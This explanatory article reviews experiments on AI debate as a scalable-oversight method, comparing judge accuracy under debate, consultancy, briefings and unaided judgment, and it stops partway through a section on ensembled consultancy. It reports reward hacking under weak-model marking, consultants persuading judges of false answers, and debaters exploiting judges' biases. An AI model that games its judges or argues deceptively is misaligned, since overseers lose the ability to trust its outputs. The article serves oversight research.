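# Comparing AI debate verdicts with consultancy, neutral briefings and unaided judgment

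## What is being compared, and why?

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems that know more than the people who check their work. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a less capable judge decides between them. Debate is meant to address the problem of scalable oversight. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines scalable oversight as rewarding AI systems correctly for behaviour that people cannot efficiently judge.

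The problem comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score or rank a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards whatever scored well. This works as long as people can tell good output from bad. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the researcher Julian Michael gives the example of a long report on public policy. A reader who does not follow the science or see the implications has no good way to tell the model how to improve the report. If that reader rewards whatever looks right, the model learns to produce reports that look right, whether or not they are.

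Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, observed this with a weaker AI model in the human's place. They trained a model on mathematics problems, with the weaker model doing all the marking. As training went on, the marks kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell. The team could see the fall only because they had the true answers, which they kept out of the training. Nobody has such answers for a policy report, so the rising marks would make the same decline look like an improvement.

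### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, suggested giving the judge a second AI system with an incentive to expose the first one's faults. Both systems see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that in this zero-sum game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, honesty is the best way to win, and systems trained to win will learn to be honest.

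Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds better because it is warmer, but the first debater points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge knew nothing about passport offices but didn't need to, because each debater had a motive to bring up what the other had left out. The exchange follows only one of many possible lines of argument, but Irving and colleagues reason that a line chosen by two strong opponents is evidence about the rest, since a debater with a better objection would have used it.

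Irving and colleagues also describe the idea using complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to solve. A judge working alone computes H(q), where q is the question and H is the judge's procedure for accepting or rejecting an answer. A judge with one adviser computes H(q, x), and the adviser needs to find only a single statement x that the judge accepts. With an opponent, the judge computes H(q, x, y), and the adviser needs an x that the judge will accept whatever reply y the opponent makes. With enough turns and perfect play, a judge who can do only quick checks could settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues call this only an analogy. Their theorem treats H as a fixed algorithm, which a human judge is not.

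"AI safety via debate" describes one small experiment, in which a program had learned to recognise handwritten digits from six visible pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When two rival agents chose the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and one for a false digit, the true digit won 88.9% of the time. The agents could choose pixels selectively but could not lie about what a pixel showed, a guarantee that almost nothing in a policy argument has.

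In their proposal, Irving and colleagues worried that a judge may cling to a false belief whatever the other side says. They also thought it easy to doubt that debate would work on complex moral questions, even if it worked on pictures. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell suggested that debate amplifies the reasoning of a strong judge and the bias of a weak one. Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, describes how debaters could amplify that bias by steering the argument towards the blind spots of a judge who makes systematic errors.

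We can't assume that debate helps, but a good deal depends on whether it does. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al., 2025) outlines an argument that an AI system is safe to deploy. One of its four main claims is that a system which does well at debate is mostly honest. Testing a claim like that requires asking what a judge would have decided without the debate.

### Four conditions, one question

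The *judge* is whoever gives the verdict. For example, the judge might be a councillor outside New York deciding whether their city should charge drivers to enter its centre, an issue they have never looked into. New York began doing this in January 2025, at $9 for a car at peak hours, and researchers have studied the results closely. In experiments, the judge may also be an AI model weaker than the ones that argue.

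In *unaided judgment*, the councillor sees only the question and answers yes or no. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran this as a separate condition, which they call direct question-answering. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked each judge for a verdict before and after the debate. Without unaided verdicts for comparison, experimenters can't tell whether correct verdicts after a debate reflect only what the judges already believed.

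In *consultancy* the councillor hears one AI advocate and can usually question it. An advocate arguing against the charge could cite a Columbia University study that found more air pollution in the South Bronx after the tolls began. It would have no reason to mention that New York's health department later looked near the big highways outside the toll zone and found no increase. The councillor could ask whether other studies disagree, but would have to think of the question. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a worst-case model of human feedback and assigned the advocate's side at random. In later variants the advocate picks its own side, or the judge reads a separate one-sided case for each answer.

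In *debate*, the councillor reads both advocates, who also read each other's arguments. The supporter says that traffic in the zone sped up by 11%. The opponent answers that the gain was 15% in the first four months and about 10% after that. The supporter replies that 10% is still a gain, and that many drivers who never pay the toll also got faster trips. The supporter also brings up the health department in response to the opponent's point about the South Bronx. In some experiments, one system instead proposes an answer and another criticises it. Elasky and colleagues describe their critic as closer to a verifier than to an advocate in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026).

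A *neutral briefing* sets out the evidence and the main considerations on each side without arguing for or recommending a verdict. On air quality, it would give the councillor the Columbia finding, the health department's finding and a Cornell University study that found significantly cleaner air in Lower Manhattan, along with the fact that the three disagree.

Each comparison between these conditions involves a different change. Moving from consultancy to debate adds an opponent, who argues for the other answer and rebuts the first debater. Either the opposing case or the rebuttals could therefore explain a difference in results. The amount of text need not be a factor, since Michael and colleagues kept it equal in each round by giving the lone consultant twice the word allowance of a single debater.

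A briefing already contains both sides, so comparing it with debate tests how the material is presented, provided that the facts are the same in both. In a debate, two parties who want to win choose what the judge reads and attack each other's choices, whereas a briefing is written by one person with no stake in the outcome, and no one replies. Irving and colleagues had this difference in mind when they wrote that debate does not list every argument about Bali's beaches and Alaska's climate. They expected debate to be worth using where the full list is too long for a person to read. The list for a road charge may fill only two pages, in which case it is much less clear what a debate would add.

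We learn the least about debate itself from comparing debate, consultancy or neutral briefings with unaided judgment, because all three give the judge additional material. A councillor who learns from one of them that New York's traffic sped up may change sides, but could also have learned it from a newspaper.

### Why there is no answer key

Experimenters who have an *answer key*, a trusted record of the right answers, can mark the verdicts and compare accuracy across conditions. Michael and colleagues had one for their questions about short stories that the judges had not read. Irving and Askell pointed out early on that if a source of truth exists for some kind of question, developers can train on it directly and have little need for debate. Developers would want debate for questions where nobody can check whether it worked. Irving and Askell advised starting with questions whose answers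 the experimenter knows and the judge does not, then working towards harder and more value-laden ones.

A key can be missing for quite different reasons, and the road charge has examples of each.

Some questions have an answer that nobody has established, such as whether New York's congestion charge changed the city's air quality. *Congestion pricing hasn’t changed much about NYC’s air quality, city report finds* (Warren, 2026) reports that the health department concluded the charge had made no difference. That contradicts Cornell's finding on Lower Manhattan and is hard to reconcile with Columbia's on the South Bronx. If an experimenter used the health department's conclusion as the answer key, judges who sided with Cornell would be marked wrong for taking a position that competent researchers hold.

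Some questions can't be answered when verdicts are collected but can be answered later. In a survey taken before New York's congestion charge began, nine in ten economists agreed that congestion in the zone would fall substantially, but most were unsure whether traffic would increase on the roads just outside it. Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2026), in *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, have since compared New York with other large American cities and found that speeds rose outside the zone too, with little sign of slowdowns anywhere. An experimenter who had collected verdicts on that question in 2024 could now check them against these findings.

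Sometimes there may be no answer to find, because the dispute is about values. Cook and colleagues found that trips got faster for neighbourhoods across the income range. That does not settle whether it is fair to charge $9 to a driver who can barely afford it, or how much of one person's money another person's time is worth. Irving and Askell expect some disagreements of this kind to last even at reflective equilibrium, the point people would reach if they had their biases pointed out, all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think. They leave to philosophers the question of whether some answers are nonetheless objectively right. They note that no such standard is available for training an AI system. It is not available for marking a judge either.

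Much work on oversight sets value disputes aside. UK AISI's agenda, for instance, assumes that an AI system's output has a quality that someone could in theory know, even if no one can see it yet. That assumption fits questions about the air over Manhattan and the traffic outside the toll zone, but probably not the question of whether the toll is fair. Julian Michael is also sceptical here, because people value different things and a debater has to know what a particular person values before it can tell which arguments are relevant.

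"Should the city charge drivers?" combines separate questions about traffic, air quality and fairness into a single yes or no. A councillor could be right about traffic, be wrong about air quality and disagree with half the city about fairness, and the verdict would show none of this.

### Better oversight or different persuasion

Suppose that 40 councillors in a group of 100 favour the charge unaided, compared with 50 in a second group of 100 after a briefing and 60 in a third after a debate (the numbers are invented). If councillors were assigned to groups at random, and the groups are large enough, the differences show that the briefing and the debate changed councillors' judgments, but not that they improved them. The debate group could have reached the same total because the debate brought out a benefit the other groups had missed, such as faster trips beyond the toll zone, or because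 the AI system arguing for the charge wrote better.

Experiments on questions with known answers show that the second explanation is possible. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) staged AI debates about detective stories in which one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's speeches to include a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The trick went to the correct side in half of the rewritten debates and to the wrong side in the other half. Across 369 human judges, verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards the side with the trick. The researchers had kept only the rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge in a trial run, so the figure reflects tricks selected for their persuasiveness, not ordinary debating style. They could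 call the shift a fault only because they knew who the culprit was, since in an unsolved case it could have looked like judges learning from a stronger argument.

Good arguments persuade, and a debate that never changed a verdict would be useless, so persuasion is a problem only when it doesn't depend on which answer is better. One condition gives *better oversight* than another if its verdicts are right more often or, when a question is about values and has no right answer, if they come closer to a standard that people can defend without pointing to the verdict itself. *Different persuasion* means that verdicts changed for reasons unrelated to which answer is better, such as length, fluency, speaking order or an appeal to what the judge already believed. A single debate can have both effects on the same judge.

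For value questions, the hard part is choosing a standard for whether the process has worked. Michael suggests that it has worked if the judge can later look back and see that their earlier position was mistaken, but concedes that a skilled manipulator could bring someone to say exactly that.

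## How has debate scored against consultancy where the right answer was known?

Human judges have usually been more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy, typically by about ten percentage points. AI judges have been much less consistent, and some have been less accurate after reading a debate than before it.

Carro and colleagues ran the newest of these experiments and reported the results in October 2026. They chose ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic passenger aircraft, mirror-image molecules and synthetic embryo models. They wrote ten pairs of statements about each one, with one true and one false statement in every pair. One true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so held back an existing market. The false statement paired with it is that the government only supported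 exploratory research and dropped the idea after deciding it was not viable.

Claude Opus 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, argued both sides. In a debate, each side had three turns of up to 100 words. A consultant defended one of the two statements over the same number of rounds, and the judge could question the consultant. Each false statement came with a false general claim, and whoever defended the statement had to argue consistently with both. In the supersonic case, that meant denying that anyone had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Carro and colleagues added this rule to stop the two debaters from moving towards the same position. The rule made the false side harder to defend in a debate, where the opponent could bring up Concorde, than in consultancy, where the consultant had no opponent.

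### Did debate beat consultancy?

Carro and colleagues studied 507 people across five conditions, but their main comparison rests on 172 of them. They tested each group's final answers against its own first answers. Among the 92 people who read a debate, the share with the right answer rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In that group, 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 switched the other way, an imbalance that chance would rarely produce. Among the 80 people who questioned a consultant, the share fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, with 16 switching to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one.

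To tell whether debate beat consultancy, one has to compare the two groups directly, because a clear change in one and no clear change in the other does not establish that they differ. The result depends on what one compares.

On final accuracy, 53 of 92 judges were right after a debate and 39 of 80 after a consultancy, a gap of 9 points. If the two formats were equally good, a gap at least that large would still turn up in about one experiment in four. The change from first to final answer favoured debate more strongly, with accuracy rising 16 points in the debate group and falling 2.5 in the consultancy group. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 3% of the time, before any correction for running several tests. However, the debate group started ten points lower, with a score below chance. Some of those first answers were presumably guesses, and a group whose guesses were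 unlucky will tend to do better on a second try, regardless of what it reads in between.

Two other conditions help with this problem. In them, another 232 people read a debate and gave a new answer on their own before discussing it with other people or with AI models. Their initial accuracy was 51.3%, the same as the consultancy group's. It rose by 11 points in one condition and by 4 in the other, so the 92 people behind the headline figure gave the result most favourable to debate. Of all 324 debate readers, 58.6% answered correctly after the debate, compared with 48.8% of people after a consultancy. Chance would produce a gap of that size about one time in nine.

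So the experiment suggests that debate works better than consultancy, but it does not settle the question. Its main weakness is that the consultancy group was too small. Reliably detecting a ten-point gap would take nearly 400 judges in each group. The consultancy judges also typed questions to an AI system in a live session, while the debate judges read a finished transcript, so the two conditions differed in more than the presence of an opponent.

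In the fifth condition, 89 people read a debate about one statement and then answered a different question on the same topic, and 58.4% were right. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions, since the score is almost the same as when judges answered the question they had read about. But the result is also consistent with guessing.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) collected far more verdicts for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, with 448 after debates and 448 after consultancies. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether claims were true or false. One claim was that homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical ones at blocking bacterial and viral aerosols. The answer key came from a dataset in which experts had checked each claim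 against scientific articles. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, argued with reference sources to cite, and the judges could ask questions in both formats.

Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The final gap of ten points would be very unlikely if the formats were equally good. The evidence is somewhat weaker than 896 independent verdicts would be, because the same people judged repeatedly and a few unusual judges could affect many of the results. A later version of the paper adds climate claims and reports a lead for debate of between 4 and 10 points across the two subjects.

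The gap between debate and consultancy was about ten points in both experiments, even though they used different topics, models and judges. One can rule out chance more confidently in one experiment than in the other.

### Who changed their minds?

The final scores combine the effects of judges abandoning right answers and judges correcting wrong ones. We can separate the two using the counts from both experiments. The debate row below for Carro and colleagues covers all three groups that answered the question they had read about.

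| | Right at first, wrong afterwards | Wrong at first, right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 25 of 157 (16%) | 58 of 167 (35%) |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 43 of 283 (15%) | 74 of 165 (45%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 85 of 275 (31%) | 79 of 173 (46%) |

Judges corrected no more wrong answers after a debate than after a consultancy. Debate scored better only because judges kept more of their right answers. In both experiments, around 15% of the judges who started out right switched to the wrong answer after a debate, compared with 31% in one experiment and 44% in the other after a consultancy.

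Consultancy scores lower because half of the consultants argue for the wrong answer, and their judges never hear the case for the right one. (Whether this makes consultancy an unfairly weak comparison is a separate question.) In Rahman and colleagues' study, consultants arguing for the truth persuaded 62 of the 83 judges (75%) who had started out wrong. Consultants arguing for a falsehood persuaded 71 of the 140 judges (51%) who had started out right.

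In Rahman and colleagues' data, 60% of the judges who faced a disagreeing consultant changed sides, counting true and false advocacy together. They suggest that such a consultant often provokes resistance, but this figure points more towards deference. Adding an opponent mainly made judges harder to talk out of a correct view.

The ten-point figure depends on how many judges are right to begin with, so it may not carry over to other settings. If nearly all judges start out wrong, few have a right answer that debate could help them keep, and on the rates above debate would have little or no lead. Oversight of very capable AI systems might well involve questions on which most judges start out wrong.

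The experiment could not show much about whether debate corrects judges whose outlook leads them astray, because a sceptical outlook barely affected how accurately people judged these particular claims. Before the debates, sceptics were right 62.0% of the time and people with mainstream views 64.2%. Carro and colleagues came closer to testing this. Among the 92 people in their main debate group, 45 held a false general belief about the topic. Only 9 of those 45 chose the right statement before the debate, and 20 did afterwards. That is a large improvement, but the group was small, more than half of them were still wrong, and the rise was not statistically significant once the team corrected for the number of tests.

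Rahman and colleagues instead emphasise that debate's lead over consultancy was larger among judges with mainstream views (15.2 points) than among sceptics (4.7 points, which chance could explain). Mainstream judges who started with the right answer abandoned it in 13% of debates and 36% of consultancies. For sceptics, the figures were 17% and 25%. In both groups, judges who started with the wrong answer corrected it about as often in debate as in consultancy.

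Rahman and colleagues tested directly whether debate's lead was larger among mainstream judges and found that chance could plausibly account for the difference between the groups. A significant lead in one group and a non-significant lead in the other do not show that the leads differ.

About half of debate's 15.2-point lead among mainstream judges, the largest in the experiment, came from consultancy making judges less accurate. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 points, while consultancy lowered it by 7.5. (The debate group had also started slightly ahead.) The full lead matters to a developer choosing between debate and consultancy, but the 6.9-point gain is more relevant to one deciding whether to give a judge any arguments at all.

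Judges also had a better sense of how much they knew after debates than after consultancies. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence in an answer and the truth (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). Lower is better, and someone who always claims to be 50% sure scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so those who heard a consultant did worse than if they had always said 50%. Carro and colleagues similarly found that consultancy raised average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale while accuracy fell slightly. Debate raised confidence less, from 58 to 68, and accuracy also rose.

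### AI judges

If debate is used to train AI systems at scale, people cannot judge every exchange, so a weaker AI model would have to do most of the judging, as in the training experiments with mathematics problems. Carro and colleagues therefore gave the same kind of debates to a range of AI judges, all weaker than the model that wrote the arguments.

Five commercial models started with accuracy between 85% and 93%. Only GPT-5.2 improved by more than chance could easily explain, from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop at the edge of what chance might produce, and the other three moved by about three points or less. Three small open models got worse, and one of them, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, no better than a coin toss.

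Claude Sonnet 4 also judged consultancies, and its score fell from 84.4% unaided to 76.6%. Its score after debate, 79.0%, was also lower than its unaided score, and the gap between the two formats is too small to be meaningful.

A model that is already right 85% of the time can improve only a little by hearing arguments, but its accuracy can fall a long way. To address this, Carro and colleagues instructed some judges to hold a true or a false general belief about the topic. Consultancy moved Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy towards 50%. It fell from 92% to 75% when the model started with a true belief, and rose from 11% to 21% when it started with a false one. A judge that tends to side with whichever advocate it hears would produce this pattern. Debate had the opposite effect. Accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with a true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with a false one, so debate seemed, if anything,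 to reinforce the model's starting belief.

That would be a serious failing in a judge, but it is hard to interpret because the model was instructed both to answer from an assigned point of view and to revise that view if it met strong enough reasons. As Carro and colleagues acknowledge, a model that stuck to a false belief may only have been following the more prominent instruction. Other models also responded differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, improved from 3.5% to 20.2% after debates when it started with a false belief.

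Rahman and colleagues got better results with AI judges. GPT-4o reached 69.8% accuracy after debates on the COVID-19 claims, about the same as the human judges. It reached 78.5% when the researchers gave it the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants to imitate and also told the debaters whom it was imitating. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, reached 70.7% after debates, 19 points higher than after consultancies.

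The same small model was one of the three that got worse after debates in Carro and colleagues' experiment. The two results are compatible because Rahman and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, while Carro and colleagues compared the judge's answer after a debate with its answer before. Debate can be much better than consultancy and still worse than no arguments. Rahman and colleagues also gave their debaters reference sources that the judge did not have. Older evidence suggests that this difference matters a good deal.

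### The hidden story

In the first experiments to find a benefit from debate with human judges, the advocates had information the judges lacked. Michael and colleagues (2023) let the advocates read a short story and kept it from the judge, who had to answer a question about it. When people did the arguing, judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. Debate had no such advantage when an AI model did the arguing, with judges right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies.

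Debate scores were higher and consultancy scores lower with human advocates, who were better at the task than AI advocates. Michael and colleagues took this as a sign that skill affects the two formats in opposite ways. A skilled debater exposes an opponent's distortions, but a skilled consultant with a bad case knows what to leave out. Summarizing these results, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the judges' errors in human consultancies to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. If the pattern holds, debate should look better against consultancy as AI advocates improve. Debate's later ten-point leads with GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 fit that expectation, but those experiments used different questions and judges, so they don't test it.

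Parrish and colleagues had earlier tried shorter debates, of only one or two turns, on the same sort of reading questions and found no benefit, in work that includes *Two-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Their judges could also skim the story within a time limit, so the advocates had less new information to offer. Either the shorter debates or the judges' access to the story could explain why Michael and colleagues found a benefit when Parrish and colleagues had not.

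Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, kept the hidden story and had AI models do all the arguing. Human judges reached 88% accuracy after debates, and AI judges 76%. Without help from the advocates, humans scored 60% and AI judges scored 48%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive without retraining them, for example by generating several candidate arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. This made judges more accurate, as one would hope if it is easier to argue well for the truth.

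Those are some of the best results debate has had, but they depend on a feature few real disputes share. Khan and colleagues gave the advocates a tool that checked each quotation against the story, so judges knew that a verified quotation was real. An advocate could choose a misleading passage but could not invent one. A councillor would have the same assurance only if someone built a tool to check the advocates' citations.

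The rise from 60% to 88% also doesn't measure how much the opposing debater helped, because judges who knew nothing about a story were likely to do better after reading parts of it. The comparison with consultancy is more informative, because a consultant can quote from the story too. Debate did better than consultancy with both human and AI judges.

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, using AI models as debaters, consultants and judges. Some questions concerned a text that only the debaters and consultants could read. Others involved mathematics, coding, logic or images, and the judge could see the whole problem. When the consultant's side was assigned at random, debate scored higher than consultancy on every kind of task, though by a smaller margin where nothing was hidden from the judge.

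Debate consistently beat consultancy, but it did not consistently beat the judge's own direct answers. It helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. On the other tasks the results were mixed, and debate sometimes lowered accuracy, especially when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them. Without the direct-answer condition, the lead over consultancy would have looked like a consistent benefit from debate, when part of it came from the harm done by consultants, who argue for the wrong answer half the time.

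That harm is worth measuring separately. In an online discussion of the results, the team explained that they scored consultancy by the judge's verdict, not by whether the consultant had argued for the truth, because they wanted to know what feedback the consultant would receive if the verdicts were used for training. A judge who accepts a false case rewards the consultant for making it. Debate's lead over consultancy is therefore a real improvement for a developer who would otherwise train on consultancy verdicts, even where the judge would have done equally well alone.

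### How far does hidden evidence explain debate's lead?

An opponent is valuable when there is an information gap because they can reveal evidence that a consultant would leave out. Suppose a story contains one sentence that settles the question. An honest consultant will quote it, but one defending the wrong answer will not, and the judge has no way to look for it. In a debate, the side defending the right answer has every reason to quote it, so the judge sees it. If the judge can read the story, a consultant's omission matters less, because a careful judge may find the sentence unaided.

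If this account is right, debate's lead should shrink when the judge can see the evidence, and the results mostly fit. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that the advantage weakens in the reading experiments when judges can see the passage, which suggests that some of the gain came from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking of arguments. Kenton and colleagues found smaller leads on mathematics, coding and logic, which also fits this account. So does the contrast between AI judges' results on the COVID-19 claims, where the debaters had sources to draw on, and on the technology questions, where the models had probably already learned the facts.

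Still, a hidden text is neither enough to give debate a lead nor strictly necessary. Michael and colleagues used one in their AI debates and found no lead. An opponent has to find the decisive sentence and make its importance clear, and their AI model may not have been good enough at that. Carro and colleagues gave their debaters no hidden text, yet their human judges seem to have gained from the debates, while the AI judges mostly did not.

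Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and least when it has to overturn a belief the judge already holds. On this view, debate's benefit depends on whether the judge already knows the relevant facts, and hiding a document from the judge is only the easiest way to ensure that they don't. Someone who has never heard of Concorde is much like someone who hasn't read the story. This interpretation fits the difference between human and AI judges well, but the study did not vary the judges' knowledge while holding everything else fixed, and people differ from AI models in many other ways.

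Hidden facts cannot fully explain debate's advantage over consultancy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports gains over consultancy in three of five model pairings on code and logic tasks where the judge could see all the information. In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong, and the judge checked what the critic said. A flaw in a computer program can be fully visible and go unnoticed until someone points to the input that breaks it. This kind of help is closer to what Irving, Christiano and Amodei had in mind in 2018, but it is harder to obtain because the judge must be able to confirm the flaw.

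The councillor deciding on a road charge falls somewhere between these cases. The studies of New York are public, but the councillor probably won't read them, so an opponent who cites the health department's finding supplies evidence that was hidden in practice. The experiments give some reason to expect debate to beat a lone advocate there, but much less on whether the charge is fair, where both sides may agree on every fact and neither has a decisive sentence to quote.

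## Is a consultant with an assigned side too weak an opponent?

Assigned consultancy is too weak an opponent to show that argument between rivals helps a judge. A debate gives the judge both cases instead of one, so it could win even if neither side made a useful rebuttal. Kenton and colleagues raised this problem with their own 2024 results, noting that consultancy was probably an easy baseline to beat because the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue that the result shows only that a judge who always hears both sides does better than one who half the time hears only the wrong side. They thought this worth knowing, but no help in finding the best method of oversight.

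There is still a good reason to use assigned consultancy: it models the worst case of human feedback, in which the judge can't tell right answers from wrong ones and training gives an AI system no reason to argue for the truth. Kenton and colleagues ran every question twice, with the consultant defending a different answer each time, so accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones count equally toward the score. A judge who believes every consultant therefore scores 50%. If consultants could choose their answer and chose correctly nine times in ten, the same judge would score 90%.

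The objection and the defence are about different claims. Debate's lead of about ten points suggests that a debate is less likely to mislead a judge than a lone consultant who may be arguing for the wrong answer, but not that the rebuttals are the reason. To test this, researchers have built harder baselines. Some let the consultant choose its side, and others give the judge both cases without rebuttals.

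### Letting the advocate choose

In open consultancy, a single advocate chooses which answer to defend. The researcher Fabien Roger proposed this in 2024 and argued that it should replace assigned consultancy as the usual comparison.

Roger argued that training can make it safe to let a possibly deceptive system pick its own side. Suppose that on one question the system can persuade the judge 80% of the time when it defends the right answer and 60% of the time when it defends the wrong one. A system trained to persuade will defend the right answer, even if it would otherwise choose the wrong one, because that wins more often. The developer can then treat the system's choice of side as the answer and will get this question right every time. With assigned consultancy, the judge would be right 80% of the time when the consultant defended the right answer and 40% of the time when it defended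 the wrong one, or 60% overall if each side is assigned equally often.

On this account, open consultancy gives the right answer whenever the truth is easier to argue for, which is also the only time assigned consultancy does better than chance. If the truth is usually easier to argue for, even an advocate unsure of what will convince the judge does best by sticking to it. An open consultant can also work through a problem before choosing an answer, whereas an advocate with an assigned side has little reason to, since half the time the working would point to the other answer. Roger therefore thought that open consultancy might sometimes beat debate as well.

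Open consultancy's advantage over assigned consultancy depends on the truth being easier to argue for. If we swap the two figures, so that the false case persuades 80% of the time and the true case 60%, a system trained to persuade will always defend the false case. Open consultancy then gets the question wrong every time, while assigned consultancy gets it right 40% of the time.

Akbir Khan, the lead author of the 2024 experiments with more persuasive debaters, saw no reason to expect this advantage for the truth when a non-expert judge hears only one side. His example was the square root of 3, which is irrational. Someone could write a plausible argument that it is rational and another that it is irrational, and a judge who sees only one of them may accept it. In a debate the judge can accept only one, so if one side wins 80% of the time, the other wins 20%, whereas in consultancy both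 could win 80% of the time. Roger's argument assumes that a case is equally persuasive whatever else the judge reads, which Khan disputes.

Khan accepted open consultancy as the better baseline for AI control, which is research on using AI systems safely even if they are trying to subvert their overseers. The danger there comes from a model's hidden aims and the limited effort available for checking it. Khan expected a lone advocate to be most misleading in scalable oversight, where the danger is that the judge doesn't understand the subject.

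The evidence on Roger's premise is mixed. In Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 experiment, truthful consultants were more likely than untruthful ones to win over a judge who disagreed, so the truth had an advantage on average. But the falsehood could still be easier to defend on many individual questions, and a well-trained open consultant would mislead the judge on all of those.

### How much does the choice change the result?

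Kenton and colleagues tested a version of open consultancy in 2024, without the training that Roger had in mind. They reused their assigned-side consultancies, keeping only those in which the consultant's side matched the answer that the same model gave when asked directly. In these, the consultant argued for the correct answer on 88% of questions about a hidden text, 84% of text questions with nothing hidden and 71% of questions involving images.

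The consultant was about equally convincing to judges whether its chosen answer was right or wrong. Judges did well when it was right and badly when it was wrong, as one would expect if they mostly went along with it. Kenton and colleagues compared this with *open debate*, in which one debater defends its preferred answer and an opponent argues for the other. Judges followed the first debater's choice less often than they followed a lone consultant's. They were somewhat less accurate when that choice was right, but much more accurate when it was wrong.

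Debate's lead in overall accuracy disappeared. On the hidden-text questions, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate. On the other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and weaker judges did worse with debate. On accuracy alone, these results support the objection that debate had led only because it was compared with consultants who were assigned a side.

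But the judge's overall accuracy depends heavily on how often the advocate is right. Suppose, using invented percentages, that a judge accepts an open consultant's answer 90% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. In open debate, the judge gives the right verdict 80% of the time when the first debater is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong. If the AI system chooses correctly on 84 of 100 questions, the judge gets 77 right with consultancy and 75 with debate. If it chooses correctly on 71, the judge gets 67 right with consultancy and 71 with debate. At 50, the figures are 50 and 65. The judge behaves the same way in all three cases, catching 10% of wrong answers with consultancy and 50% with debate.

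Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues take this to its extreme with OpenTrust, a method in which the AI system picks an answer and the judge always accepts it. When free to choose, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, defended the right answer to more than 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems. On questions like these, OpenTrust would outscore most methods that rely on a weak judge, even though it involves no oversight. High accuracy with an open consultant may therefore mean only that today's models are usually right and usually honest. A developer worried about a future model that is neither has reason to prefer the 50/50 split.

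A consultant with an assigned side may not be the hardest opponent for a judge, though. Kenton and colleagues compared consultants arguing for wrong answers, and judges did worse when the model itself had preferred the wrong answer than when it had been assigned one. They attribute this to question difficulty, since the questions a model gets wrong tend to be harder for the judge too. Wrong answers assigned at random will include many that the judge can easily reject, while a model's own mistakes are probably harder to catch.

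### Both sides without a debate

Another way to strengthen the baseline is to keep the assigned sides but let the judge hear both. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, tested two ways to do this, using questions about short stories that the judge could not read. They trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, to act as debater or consultant, and used a version of GPT-4-Turbo as the judge.

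In *ensembled consultancy*, the judge reads each one-sided case separately and the experimenter averages the resulting probabilities. This corrects for a judge that is too easily convinced. Suppose the judge is 80% sure of answer A after reading the case for A, and 70% sure of answer B after reading the case for B. With assigned consultancy, the judge would accept whichever case it was given. Averaging gives A a probability of 55%, the mean of 80% and 30%, so the verdict goes to the answer with the more convincing case.

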